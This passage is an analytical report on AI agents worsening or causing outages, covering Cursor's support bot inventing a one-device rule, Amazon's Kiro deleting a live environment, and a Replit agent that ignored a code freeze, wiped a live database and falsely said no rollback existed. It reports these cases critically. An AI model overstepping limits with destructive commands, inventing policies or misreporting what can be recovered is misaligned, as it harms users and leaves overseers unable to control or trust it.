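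Sam's answer also carried more weight than a stranger's guess because it came from the company's own support address. Courts and tribunals may hold companies to such statements. In an earlier case, Air Canada had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. *AI Gone Wild*, a commentary on that case by the law firm Manatt, warns that a company will most likely be bound by its chatbot's advice, accurate or not. This helps customers when a chatbot promises them too much, but Cursor's customers were told about a restriction and had nothing to gain from holding the company to it.

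The extent of the harm is unknown because Anysphere has not said how many people received the false answer or cancelled because of it. The New York Times wrote of "several customers", in a passage reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, and freeCodeCamp says that "multiple users" were given the same invented rule. Goldman's article opens with "a wave of cancellations" but later mentions only reports of users cancelling, and Anysphere did not respond to her request for comment. The one refund Truell mentioned is the only loss the company is known to have confirmed. Any lasting damage was small compared with Anysphere's growth. In April 2025 the company was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of nearly $10 billion, and by December *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) described it as a $29 billion startup.

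### A bot with a person's name

The emails did not make clear that Sam was an AI system, and some customers objected to that in itself. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote on LinkedIn that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human", and that company leaders should understand that AI makes mistakes and cannot take responsibility for them.

Customers who think an employee wrote a support email have good reason to believe it, because employees normally know their company's policies. If they know a program wrote it, they may check the claim against the terms of service or ask for a person. The label Anysphere introduced therefore addresses the misplaced trust, but it doesn't make the answer correct, and a customer with no other source of information may have to rely on it anyway.

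Labeling AI replies can also hurt the company, which may explain why some firms don't do it. Sanketh Balakrishna, an engineering manager at the monitoring company Datadog, told Goldman that knowing the only support available was an error-prone AI system could undermine confidence. Without labels, though, customers have to guess whether AI wrote a reply. Melanie Warrick, who co-founded a health-care startup, told Goldman that Cursor's coding agent had shown her a "try again in a few minutes" error that never cleared, and that support sent the same canned, "likely AI-generated" response several times. If she was right that AI wrote the replies, this is a second case of an AI system at Cursor failing to recognize a fault, though this time it seems to have repeated itself rather than invented anything. Warrick stopped using the agent and blamed both the fault and the effort of chasing a fix,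 so it's hard to say how much the replies contributed to her decision.

### Would a person have said the same?

Human support staff also read from scripts, misdiagnose faults and defend policies they don't understand. Posts on Cursor's forum support this objection more than most retellings of the story suggest.

People there had been giving advice similar to Sam's. In *Unable to login*, a user with a version of Cursor built in late February 2025 couldn't log in, and a helper suggested not using the account on two devices at once. The login later started working for no clear reason, but the user concluded that Cursor restricted customers to one device and complained that the payment page should say so in bold. In *Frequent Re-login Issues with Cursor Across Multiple Devices*, a user inferred from the logouts alone that Cursor's "login policy has become stricter", and another user's answer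 was to buy two accounts.

In the Cursor forum thread *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, helpers told v-machine that one account could cover two or three computers, but that using them at the same time might be flagged as misuse. So Truell was right that Cursor had no rule of one device per subscription, though forum helpers did tell people to use one device at a time. Sam's version may have been a garbled form of that advice, or entirely invented.

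The difference matters because many of the people who complained were using one machine at a time, as the forum advised, and Cursor still logged them out, so the genuine advice did not explain their problem. At least one person writing for the company saw this. A reply further down in *Auto logout frequently* repeats that customers can use Cursor on only one machine at a time, but adds that the logouts were probably an unintended side effect of recent changes and that a fix should come within 24 hours. The writer knew roughly the same rule that Sam was enforcing, but also knew that something was broken.

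A person working only from a script might well have done no better than Sam. Someone who received the same complaint five times in a morning might have told an engineer, but support staff under pressure to close tickets don't always do that. The forum's clearer advantage was that it was public. When a reply there was wrong or incomplete, other users could respond with version numbers and session counts. Sam emailed one customer at a time, and nobody could correct those emails until a recipient posted about them.

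The objection therefore weakens the case as evidence about AI in particular. But the agent's reply still made the problem worse than no reply would have, which is the comparison that matters here, whatever an employee might have written.

### Support agents since then

Anysphere kept using AI for support. According to Nolan, Truell told a conference in December 2025 that an internal AI help desk was handling 80 percent of employees' support tickets. That figure doesn't show how often the system is wrong. Employees are also in a better position than customers to notice a made-up company policy.

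In February 2026, ten months after Cursor's apology, a user of a British legal-advice forum on Reddit asked what to do about an AI chat assistant that had invented an 80 percent discount and offered it to a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a Syracuse University law article, cites the post and argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot tells people. The story rests on one anonymous account, and it is not a case of amplification because nothing was broken before the chatbot made its offer. It suggests, however, that a support agent could still make a commitment in a company's name without anyone approving it.

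freeCodeCamp puts Cursor first in a collection of things that AI systems have made up, and describes most of the examples as "very, very recent". Such collections show that the problem persists in newer models, but they can't show how common it is, because they leave out the support emails that were correct and the false ones that no customer questioned. An estimate would require a company to compare its agent's explanations with the causes its engineers later found. Researchers have begun to do this for agents that diagnose server faults, as the laboratory tests discussed below show.

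## The outages of November 2026: automated accounts and false explanations

In November 2026, several large American organizations had outages within a week, and false explanations spread on social media. A monitoring firm estimated that automated accounts wrote almost a third of the posts promoting those explanations. Nobody has shown that AI agents ran the accounts or that the posts prolonged any outage. At most, the accounts made it harder for the public to understand what had broken, so this is a borderline case of AI agents making an outage worse.

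The outages began on Thursday, November 12. Most of the causes in the table come from *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) and *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The details on United and the National Security Agency (NSA) come from *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

| Date | Organization | What failed | Cause given |
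|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 12–13 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other services, for almost 24 hours | An old software bug, more traffic and less server capacity |
| Nov. 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of 22 control centers | A flood of data that destabilized old equipment |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments, for hours | A software bug |
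| Nov. 16 | United Airlines | Applications that pilots use, for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| Nov. 17 | NSA | An internal network for classified information | None, though officials ruled out a cyberattack |

Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay also failed that week, as did Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software. Apple blamed a technical problem.

The FAA halted flights nationwide for about four hours, delaying more than 10,000, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026). The flood of data came during an upgrade of the agency's telecommunications network. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that early investigations pointed to a contractor, L3Harris, which was updating old technology at a remote site. On November 17, the FAA and L3Harris were still looking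 for the root cause.

### Microsoft's dormant bug

Microsoft's preliminary report, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the outage to a July update to the company's gateway servers, which pass traffic to its online services. Under heavy load, the update made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because they focused on weaker machines, where it does less harm. On November 12, Teams traffic moved to the gateways that also carry email while nearly 14 percent of their capacity was out of service. Whenever a server froze, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then froze too, and within two hours more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. Those that came back met a backlog of traffic and failed again,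 much as AWS's lease manager had done a year earlier. Engineers could not quickly reverse an update more than three months old, so they had to write a new one.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, changes one detail by attributing the missing capacity to planned maintenance, which the preliminary report had described as an unrelated issue from the day before. It adds that the extra traffic and reduced capacity together caused a disruption only because of the bug. Microsoft told reporters that the outage had nothing to do with AI agents. The automatic system that moved traffic from failed servers to working ones amplified the original fault.

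### Three views of AI's role

On the evening of November 16, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". According to Lichtenberg, Mullin was repeating the theory of a technology industry contact, whom he would not name. The theory was that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one anonymous person and doesn't identify a program that did this at any of the affected organizations. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98 percent certain that they were not a cyberattack. The next day he gave reporters a milder explanation, that organizations were putting "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems" (quoted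 in Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

The AI critic Gary Marcus shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He suggested that outside researchers might be able to test the companies' explanations against public logs.

Senator Mark Warner's office was more specific. A spokesperson told Forlini (2026), for *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched security patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, and attackers have similar models, so companies are hurrying to fix the flaws first. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress about the same link.

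The evidence for the rush to patch is stronger. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had 3,000 employees patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, and hired 1,000 contractors to help. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that companies don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while the testing goes on. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies work through the underlying problems. Until then, he thinks the disruption is worth it, just as it is worth closing a cracked bridge before it collapses.

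The patching explanation gained a named source inside an affected company on November 24, when *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, had attributed the recent glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching. Patching probably doesn't explain everything that Bank of America's customers experienced, because some of them had reported delays in transactions involving Chase. Chase's problems may also have come from patching, since an FBI official traced them to software that Chase had released earlier that day, but a software release is not necessarily a security patch.

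The account fits the other large outages less well. The FAA was replacing old network equipment. At Microsoft, the faulty update was months old and did no visible harm until traffic rose. Microsoft's denial covers cyberattacks and AI agents, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped write the July update or found the problem the update was meant to fix.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software monitoring company Honeycomb, doubted that AI was to blame. She told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, "a decades-old phenomenon", and had nothing to do with writing code or using AI to ship it. She was right about how Microsoft's outage spread, but she went too far in ruling out code as a cause. According to Microsoft's own report, the servers would have coped without the defect in the code. Warner's office and Fong-Jones were also partly answering different questions, since a rushed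 patch can start an outage that then grows through a cascade.

Even if Warner's office is right, the patches would have started the outages rather than amplified them. A program with an undiscovered security flaw still works for its users, so a patch that breaks the program is the original fault, even if an AI agent applied the patch. AI would have contributed by finding flaws faster than people could safely fix them.

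### How unusual the week was

Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about services, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days ending November 16, its highest weekly total in a year. But Walker also reports three major outages in the preceding 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Complaints depend on how many people use a service and how much they need it, so a few failures in very widely used services can produce a record week for complaints without any rise in the number of outages. Deutscher puts the number of people who lost access to their Microsoft email at 450 million. Fong-Jones saw very little in common among the incidents, and the security expert Bruce Schneier told Walker that people see patterns whether or not they are there.

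### What the suspected bots posted

Many people on social media saw a pattern in the outages. Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, reports that PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, analyzed posts about six of them. PeakMetrics sorted the posts by whether they promoted a conspiracy theory and whether the account was likely to be a bot.

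The most popular theory was that all the outages were connected. More than half of the posts about Chase linked its outage to others, such as Microsoft's or the FAA's. Somebody invented a statement by Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, which fed speculation that North Korean and Russian hackers had attacked the banks. During Microsoft's outage, suspected bots posted identical messages linking it to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and to bank outages in Japan and Paraguay.

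Suspected bots wrote roughly 30 percent of the conspiratorial posts. The share was 26 percent among those about Microsoft, 31 percent for Bank of America and 34 percent for Workday. It was 28 percent among posts that linked Chase's outage to other disruptions.

These numbers mean little without the bots' share of other posts for comparison. Sabin gives that share only for Workday, where suspected bots wrote 27 percent of the other posts. Their share of the conspiratorial posts was seven percentage points higher, but people still wrote about two-thirds of those. For Microsoft, the bots' share of conspiratorial posts was slightly lower than their share of ordinary posts about Workday.

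PeakMetrics has found similar shares of bot posts on subjects unrelated to outages. In January 2026 it attributed about a third of posts about immigration raids in Minneapolis to bots, according to Axios' *Bots fuel social media discourse about ICE in Minneapolis* (2026). PeakMetrics' own *Human Led. Bot Amplified. The Tylenol–Autism Conversation* attributes nearly 30 percent of posts on X about a supposed link between Tylenol and autism to bots. The 30 percent figure for the outages may be what PeakMetrics' method usually finds when a subject is in the news.

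That method can also misclassify accounts. For the Minneapolis study, PeakMetrics, a private firm, judged accounts by their age, their posting patterns, how often they repeated content and whether they acted together with other accounts. These are reasonable signs of automation, but people also repeat each other, especially when millions of them have just lost access to their email. Sabin gives no error rate for the firm's classifications.

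### Bots and AI agents

A bot need not be an AI agent. A short script can repost anything containing the word "outage" without using a language model or assessing what caused the outage. Marketing Brew (2025) reports that 93 percent of the likely bot activity in the painkiller case was reposts of existing content. PeakMetrics found that the bots in that case had not created the story and that their activity rose just after people's did. The identical posts about Microsoft are consistent with the same kind of copying, although a language model could have written the original.

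It is also unclear who ran the accounts and why. A PeakMetrics spokesperson told Sabin that most of the activity was aimed at "gaming the platforms' algorithms", and that the company saw some foreign influence but could not say how many bots had ties to foreign governments. The headline of Rothman's *Suspected Foreign Bots Fuel Conspiracy Theories and Panic Over Tech Outages* (2026) goes further. If the operators wanted to spread rumors, the accounts worked as intended, and the case has little in common with Cursor's, where the company wanted its agent to give correct answers.

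The accounts were reacting to faults that would have happened without them, and there is little sign that they added to the harm. None of the organizations said that social media posts had delayed its repairs. No reports describe customers withdrawing their money because of false claims about hacked banks, though such claims could conceivably have that effect. In Washington, the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked for briefings and wondered aloud about "malignant activity", while Senator Josh Hawley said it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the outages were unconnected. Nothing shows that either man got the idea from a bot. They could as easily have got it from the news. Fortune, for example, ran Lichtenberg's careful article under a headline about an attack by "rogue AI".

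To show that bots amplified the false explanations, researchers would need to know how many people believed them only because they saw the bots' posts. Post counts don't measure this, because a post that a bot pushes up a platform's rankings may reach far more people than its share of the total suggests, and many bot posts probably reach almost nobody.

The data provide more evidence about the effect of silence. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, after the outage had passed 12 hours, and by then almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. Sabin infers that conspiracy theories had more opportunity to spread the longer an outage continued without a clear explanation. That is plausible, but Sabin gives no share for the first day, so part of the increase may only reflect more people talking about the outage. Microsoft sent customers its preliminary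 report on November 15, two days after service returned.

Giret (2026) reports in *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage* that Microsoft plans large changes so that it can deal with major outages within an hour. Shorter outages would leave less time for rumors to build up, but they wouldn't prevent rumors altogether. Chase's disruption lasted only hours, and most posts about it still tied it to other failures.

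## Amazon's two disputed incidents: a deleted environment and a wrong answer

AI tools played some part in two outages at Amazon, in December 2025 and March 2026, and the company blames "user error" for both. In the first, engineers reportedly let a coding agent fix a problem, and it deleted the environment in which a live service ran. In the second, an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon has not said what, if anything, was broken before the AI tools became involved, so neither case clearly shows an agent making an outage worse. But they illustrate how an agent could do so, either by damaging the system directly or by misleading the person working on it.

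### Kiro and Cost Explorer

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to customers and wants its own engineers to use. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four unnamed people, that AWS engineers had let Kiro make some changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use was down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays the report, Amazon wrote an internal postmortem about the outage.

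The system was Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. Amazon says that the interruption affected only this service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China. Customers' own software doesn't need Cost Explorer to run, so the harm was probably small. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but has not given a duration of its own.

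An environment is the set of servers, settings and software in which a service runs. Deleting and rebuilding one is an ordinary repair in cloud computing, because engineers often keep the building instructions as code and can rerun them. This may fix a developer's test copy in a few minutes, but on a live system it leaves customers without the service until the new environment works. Kiro may have chosen a remedy that suits a test copy, but nobody has published its reasoning. Amazon has not confirmed the deletion, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company's statement did not deny it either.

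An agent has confused live and disposable systems in at least one other case. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased the live systems behind a website run by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev had made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, so the automation could not tell the real system from the duplicates it was supposed to clean up. The site had been working for his users, so the agent caused this outage rather than worsening an existing one. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS.

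### What was Kiro trying to fix?

The only public description of Kiro's task comes from a senior AWS employee, who told the Financial Times that engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention". The employee was describing two outages at once, and software engineers use "issue" for a failing service but also for any work item, including a request for a new feature. Amazon's statement doesn't clarify the task, because it uses "the issue" to mean the outage itself.

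How well the case fits the three-part test depends on this missing fact. If Cost Explorer was already failing for customers and Kiro's remedy kept it down longer, the case is a clear example of amplification. If Kiro was fixing a minor defect, the case is borderline, because the agent did nearly all the harm. If Kiro was making a routine change, there was no original fault and it broke a working service. The word "resolve" makes a routine change somewhat less likely, but one word from an anonymous source isn't conclusive.

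Even less is known about the other outage the employee mentioned, which reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon's statement called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that there had been a second event, but that it had taken place elsewhere within Amazon.

### Inherited permissions

Amazon told The Stack that the Kiro incident was a problem of access control rather than AI autonomy, and that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a *role* is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

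The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS treated its AI tools, including Kiro, as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. In both outages, the engineers could also make changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

An agent that inherits permissions in this way gets an engineer's access, but whether it is as careful as the engineer depends on its model and instructions. A company may tolerate a role that is too broad because the people who hold it would hesitate to delete a live service. The excess access may therefore do no harm for years and become dangerous only when somebody starts an agent under that role.

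Broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but Amazon's account doesn't explain why nobody stopped it. The company says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", so somebody either approved the deletion or had changed the settings to let Kiro act without authorization. The employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests that the settings had been changed. In that case, the engineer who changed them may not have known about the command until Cost Explorer went down. If an engineer did approve the command, they had a chance to stop it but may not have understood what it would do.

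### The retail outages of March 2026

Three months later, Amazon's shopping site began to fail, with four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The best documented began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday, March 5. Complaints on Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m., Rooprai reports for Reuters. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Proceed with caution*. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", meaning a release of new code.

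The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the note listed "novel GenAI usage" among the contributing factors and said safeguards for it were not yet fully established.

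Before the meeting, somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document. Nolan credits this discovery to CNBC, while Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions. Whoever deleted it could plausibly have been removing an embarrassing fact or correcting a draft that exaggerated AI's role. Amazon's later claim that AI was involved in only one of the incidents fits the second explanation, but Amazon was responding to the news coverage, so the claim is not independent evidence.

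In that response, Amazon said that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that AWS was not affected. Amazon didn't specify in the response which outage the advice contributed to, how long that outage lasted or how many orders were lost.

Some accounts link the advice to the six-hour outage. The headline of Roytburg's article says that the site crashed because of the advice, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the outages and the wiki as one story that ended in "lost orders". Amazon has not made this link, though it is possible, since an engineer who trusted bad advice could have deployed faulty code that a person wrote. NDTV, citing Business Insider, says that the outages disrupted customers' orders and that one was related to Amazon's AI assistant Q,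 which may be the tool that gave the advice. The 22,000 complaints on Downdetector don't measure lost orders, because most people who give up on a purchase don't report it there.

The March case is harder to fit to the test than Kiro's, because not even an anonymous source says the engineer was fixing something. The wiki was already outdated, but that alone doesn't stop anyone from shopping, so it wasn't an outage. If the engineer was doing routine work, the change that followed the advice was the original fault.

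### How an old page becomes bad advice

A company wiki page becomes outdated when the system it describes changes and nobody updates the page. When someone later asks an agent about the system, the agent searches for relevant text. The outdated page can match the question as well as a current one because it uses the same names for the same parts. The agent then writes a new answer in the present tense, and the person who asked may never see the page's five-year-old date or the name of its author, who has left the company.

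Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the wiki page was only indirect evidence. It recorded what somebody had once believed about the system, which could differ from how the system worked now.

Amazon's word "inferred" leaves open whether the AI tool repeated the page accurately or drew a false conclusion from it. Wharton assumes that the tool misinterpreted the page, and argues that language models cannot reason about cause and effect. The incident is poor evidence for that, because even a perfect reasoner would give wrong advice if its only information was a wrong page. A better agent might have compared the page with the running system, if it had access. Wharton's recommendation that companies make agents cite up-to-date sources is more useful, because the engineer could at least check the date of the source.

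David Loker, a vice president at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan that large companies will find AI tools harder to adopt because their old code has less documentation and is harder for an AI system to search. He described an assistant that wrote plausible code based on false assumptions about the system. The code might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the company's database. CodeRabbit sells a remedy for this problem, so Loker has an interest in stressing it.

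### Doing the damage and giving the advice

Limits on permissions could have prevented the deletion of the environment, but probably not the March incident. The engineer who made the mistake in March presumably needed access to the retail systems, and a read-only agent could have given the same advice.

Having a person carry out the change adds a chance to catch the mistake, but how much it helps depends on what that person knows. An engineer who asks an agent about an unfamiliar system is as badly placed to judge the answer as Bainbridge's operators were to check their computer. During an outage, the engineer would also have less time to seek a second opinion.

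Cursor's customers also trusted a false answer, but they could do little more than cancel their subscriptions, whereas Amazon's engineer could change a system that served the public.

The two routes also leave different evidence. When an agent runs a command, the system's logs normally record it, although they may attribute it to the engineer whose role the agent was using. Bad advice leaves a trace only if the company keeps the conversation or the engineer mentions it afterwards. Investigators are therefore likely to record some outages as ordinary human mistakes when an AI tool had misled someone.

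### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon argues that the Kiro outage could have happened with any developer tool, or without one, because the role was misconfigured. It told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was "a coincidence" and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The argument has some force, because people set an agent's permissions, and a narrower role would have blocked the deletion even if Kiro had attempted it. Grigorev, who had no product to defend, also blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

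But "user error" doesn't explain why Kiro deleted the environment, because the broad role only made the deletion possible. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same mistake but points out that an AI agent made this one. To call AI's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would need to show that an engineer with the same role and task would have been about as likely to delete the environment.

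flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile blog post, objects that nothing was misconfigured. If AWS routinely gave its AI tools an engineer's full access without peer review, then that access was part of the design. Both accounts can be true. This engineer's role may have been broader than AWS intended, while the practice of passing roles on to agents was deliberate. In that case, correcting the one role would leave every other agent with whatever access its user happened to have.

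The label "AI error" has problems too. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Kiro malfunctioned and made "unauthorized changes". The entry is AI-generated and goes beyond the evidence. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. A poor choice of remedy is also not necessarily a malfunction. The label leaves out the people who gave Kiro the task and the access, and the lack of a second approval.

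In March, Amazon said that bad advice from an AI tool was part of what led to the outage, but also that "the cause was unrelated to AI". Both statements can be true only if "the cause" means the thing most worth fixing. Amazon's best defense is that an engineer who read the outdated wiki directly might have made the same mistake, although that engineer would at least have seen the page. Whether the cause is described as AI or as unrelated to AI, the description doesn't explain the size of the outage. Amazon says its systems allowed the error to have a "broader impact than it should have", which is a failure of the safeguards around both the engineer and the AI tool.

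Calling the incidents "user error" also implies that the engineers themselves chose to rely on AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80 percent weekly use and was tracking adoption closely. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had come to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, and it may not describe the engineers in either incident. But in a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, only 48 percent said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. The survey was by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. If half of developers sometimes skip the check, a company should expect such errors and plan for them.

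Both sides have reasons to favor their own account. Amazon sells Kiro, so it would rather blame an access role than the product. Some of its engineers reportedly resent having to use Kiro instead of rival tools, and the Financial Times' sources were unnamed employees. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how often changes made with and without AI tools cause outages in similar systems. Amazon presumably has much of this data but hasn't published it. The Stack observes that AWS releases only about one full public postmortem a year, and the one for Cost Explorer was not public.

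### What Amazon changed

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for "production access", the ability to change systems that customers use. The Decoder writes that these measures seem hard to reconcile with the claim that a user was to blame, but this is a weak argument because peer review also protects against user error. The Stack makes the better criticism that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves only the access, the agent can still run a destructive command afterwards.

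Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health-care technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production. That rule would have protected Cost Explorer whatever Kiro tried to do, but in an outage somebody has to be able to change the live system quickly. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, warned that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". Withholding a permission does create a hard boundary, and a triage agent that Amazon later built on Kiro, discussed below, has read-only access.

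On February 18, the day before the Financial Times published its report, Amazon had also released a bug-fixing mode for Kiro, meant to let an agent fix a specific problem without changing too much else. The mode is relevant to which fix an agent chooses, which permissions don't address, but Amazon has not connected it to the December outage.

On the retail side, Amazon says it updated its internal guidance but doesn't say whether it corrected the wiki. It also reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV, engineers must document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the aim is to add "controlled friction" while the company works on longer-term safeguards.

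The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Wharton presents this rule as fact, but Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists. The denial is compatible with the reset if the two reviews apply to every change, with or without AI. Those reviews would catch bad advice only if at least one reviewer knew the system well enough not to rely on the same outdated wiki or AI tool.

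## Replit and PocketOS: agents that met an error and deleted a database

Amazon has not said what Kiro was trying to fix, but two founders who lost databases to coding agents have given much more detail. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin's agent reportedly found a database that looked empty. In April 2026, Jer Crane's reportedly found a credential that didn't match. Both agents responded to these small errors by deleting live data.

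### An empty result during a code freeze

Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He was trying out Replit, an online service where an AI agent writes and runs the program a user describes, an approach called "vibe coding". According to a Fast Company passage quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days building a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing, and came back to find the records gone.

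| | Replit, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Original fault** | Database queries returned nothing |
| **Agent's reading** | The database was empty, so changing it was safe |
| **Action** | Ran a command that altered the live database, despite the freeze |
| **What it told Lemkin** | It had deleted everything, and a rollback was impossible |
| **Final harm** | Temporary loss of 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 companies' |

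The first two rows are based on what the agent wrote when Lemkin questioned it. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it*, his screenshots show the agent saying that it "panicked" after seeing an empty database and assumed that the push would be safe. LatestLY gives the command as "npm run db:push". A command with that name usually makes a database's tables match their description in the code, and it can discard whatever doesn't fit. This is harmless on an empty database, and developers do it all the time, but on a full one it can erase the records.

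So it was dangerous to assume that "no results" meant "no data". A query can also return nothing because it looks in the wrong table or because the program has connected to the wrong database. It isn't clear which of these happened here, if either did. Something else could also have emptied the tables first, in which case the agent confessed to damage it hadn't done. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on July 20 that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and called this "unacceptable". His post is better evidence than the agent's admission, because he could presumably see the company's logs and had reason to deny the deletion.

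Masad also wrote in his post that the agent was working "in development", where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. But SaaStr explains that the app's preview and live versions shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realized. The agent's assumption would have been much safer if the platform had given each version its own database.

The freeze did not block the command because it consisted only of instructions. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and a directive file told the agent to make no more changes "without explicit permission". SaaStr says that nobody could have enforced a true freeze on Replit at the time.

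Whether the case meets the three-part test depends on what caused the empty results. If they came from a real fault, the agent made it far worse, but if the agent had just written a bad query, it caused both the error and the loss. "Outage" also overstates what followed, since Lemkin was still building the app and there are no reports of customers losing a service.

### The claim that nobody could restore the data

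A rollback returns a project to an earlier saved state. Lemkin wrote that the agent told him Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had "destroyed all database versions". The company's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, promised the opposite: a rollback would also undo "any database changes". Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. (Fortune (2025) says that he recovered the data "manually", and Fast Company credits Replit, but all three agree that it came back.)

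The agent's false claim about the rollback was a second failure with a separate cause. It deleted the records because it misjudged the state of the database, but according to SaaStr, it was wrong about the rollback because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Like Cursor's support agent, it made up an answer. Fixing the first problem would not have fixed the second, so the agent could still have misinformed anyone who lost data for another reason.

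The agent's false claim that no rollback existed made the deletion more dangerous. With a working rollback, a deleted database is a short interruption, but if its owner believes that no rollback exists, the data is lost for good even though the saved copy is intact. SaaStr says that the agent's claim "nearly prevented data recovery".

Even someone who doesn't give up can lose a lot of time. People who think their data is gone start to rebuild it, and then have to merge the new records with the old ones if those turn up. Saved copies also expire. If a provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours, and nobody challenges a false claim that the data is gone within that time, it can no longer be recovered.

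Lemkin repeated the claim, posting that there was "No ability to rollback". Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that nobody could reverse the operation and cited the AI's own logs as confirmation. The magazine had treated the agent's mistaken opinion of the damage as a record of it.

The Stack asks why Lemkin believed the agent when the guide contradicted it. One reason is that he was working without a developer, so the agent that had caused the loss was also the closest he had to an expert on it. The agent had just run the command, and a person who had done that would probably know what it had destroyed. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. He could test the agent's claim by pressing a button, while Cursor's customers had no easy way to test what Sam told them.

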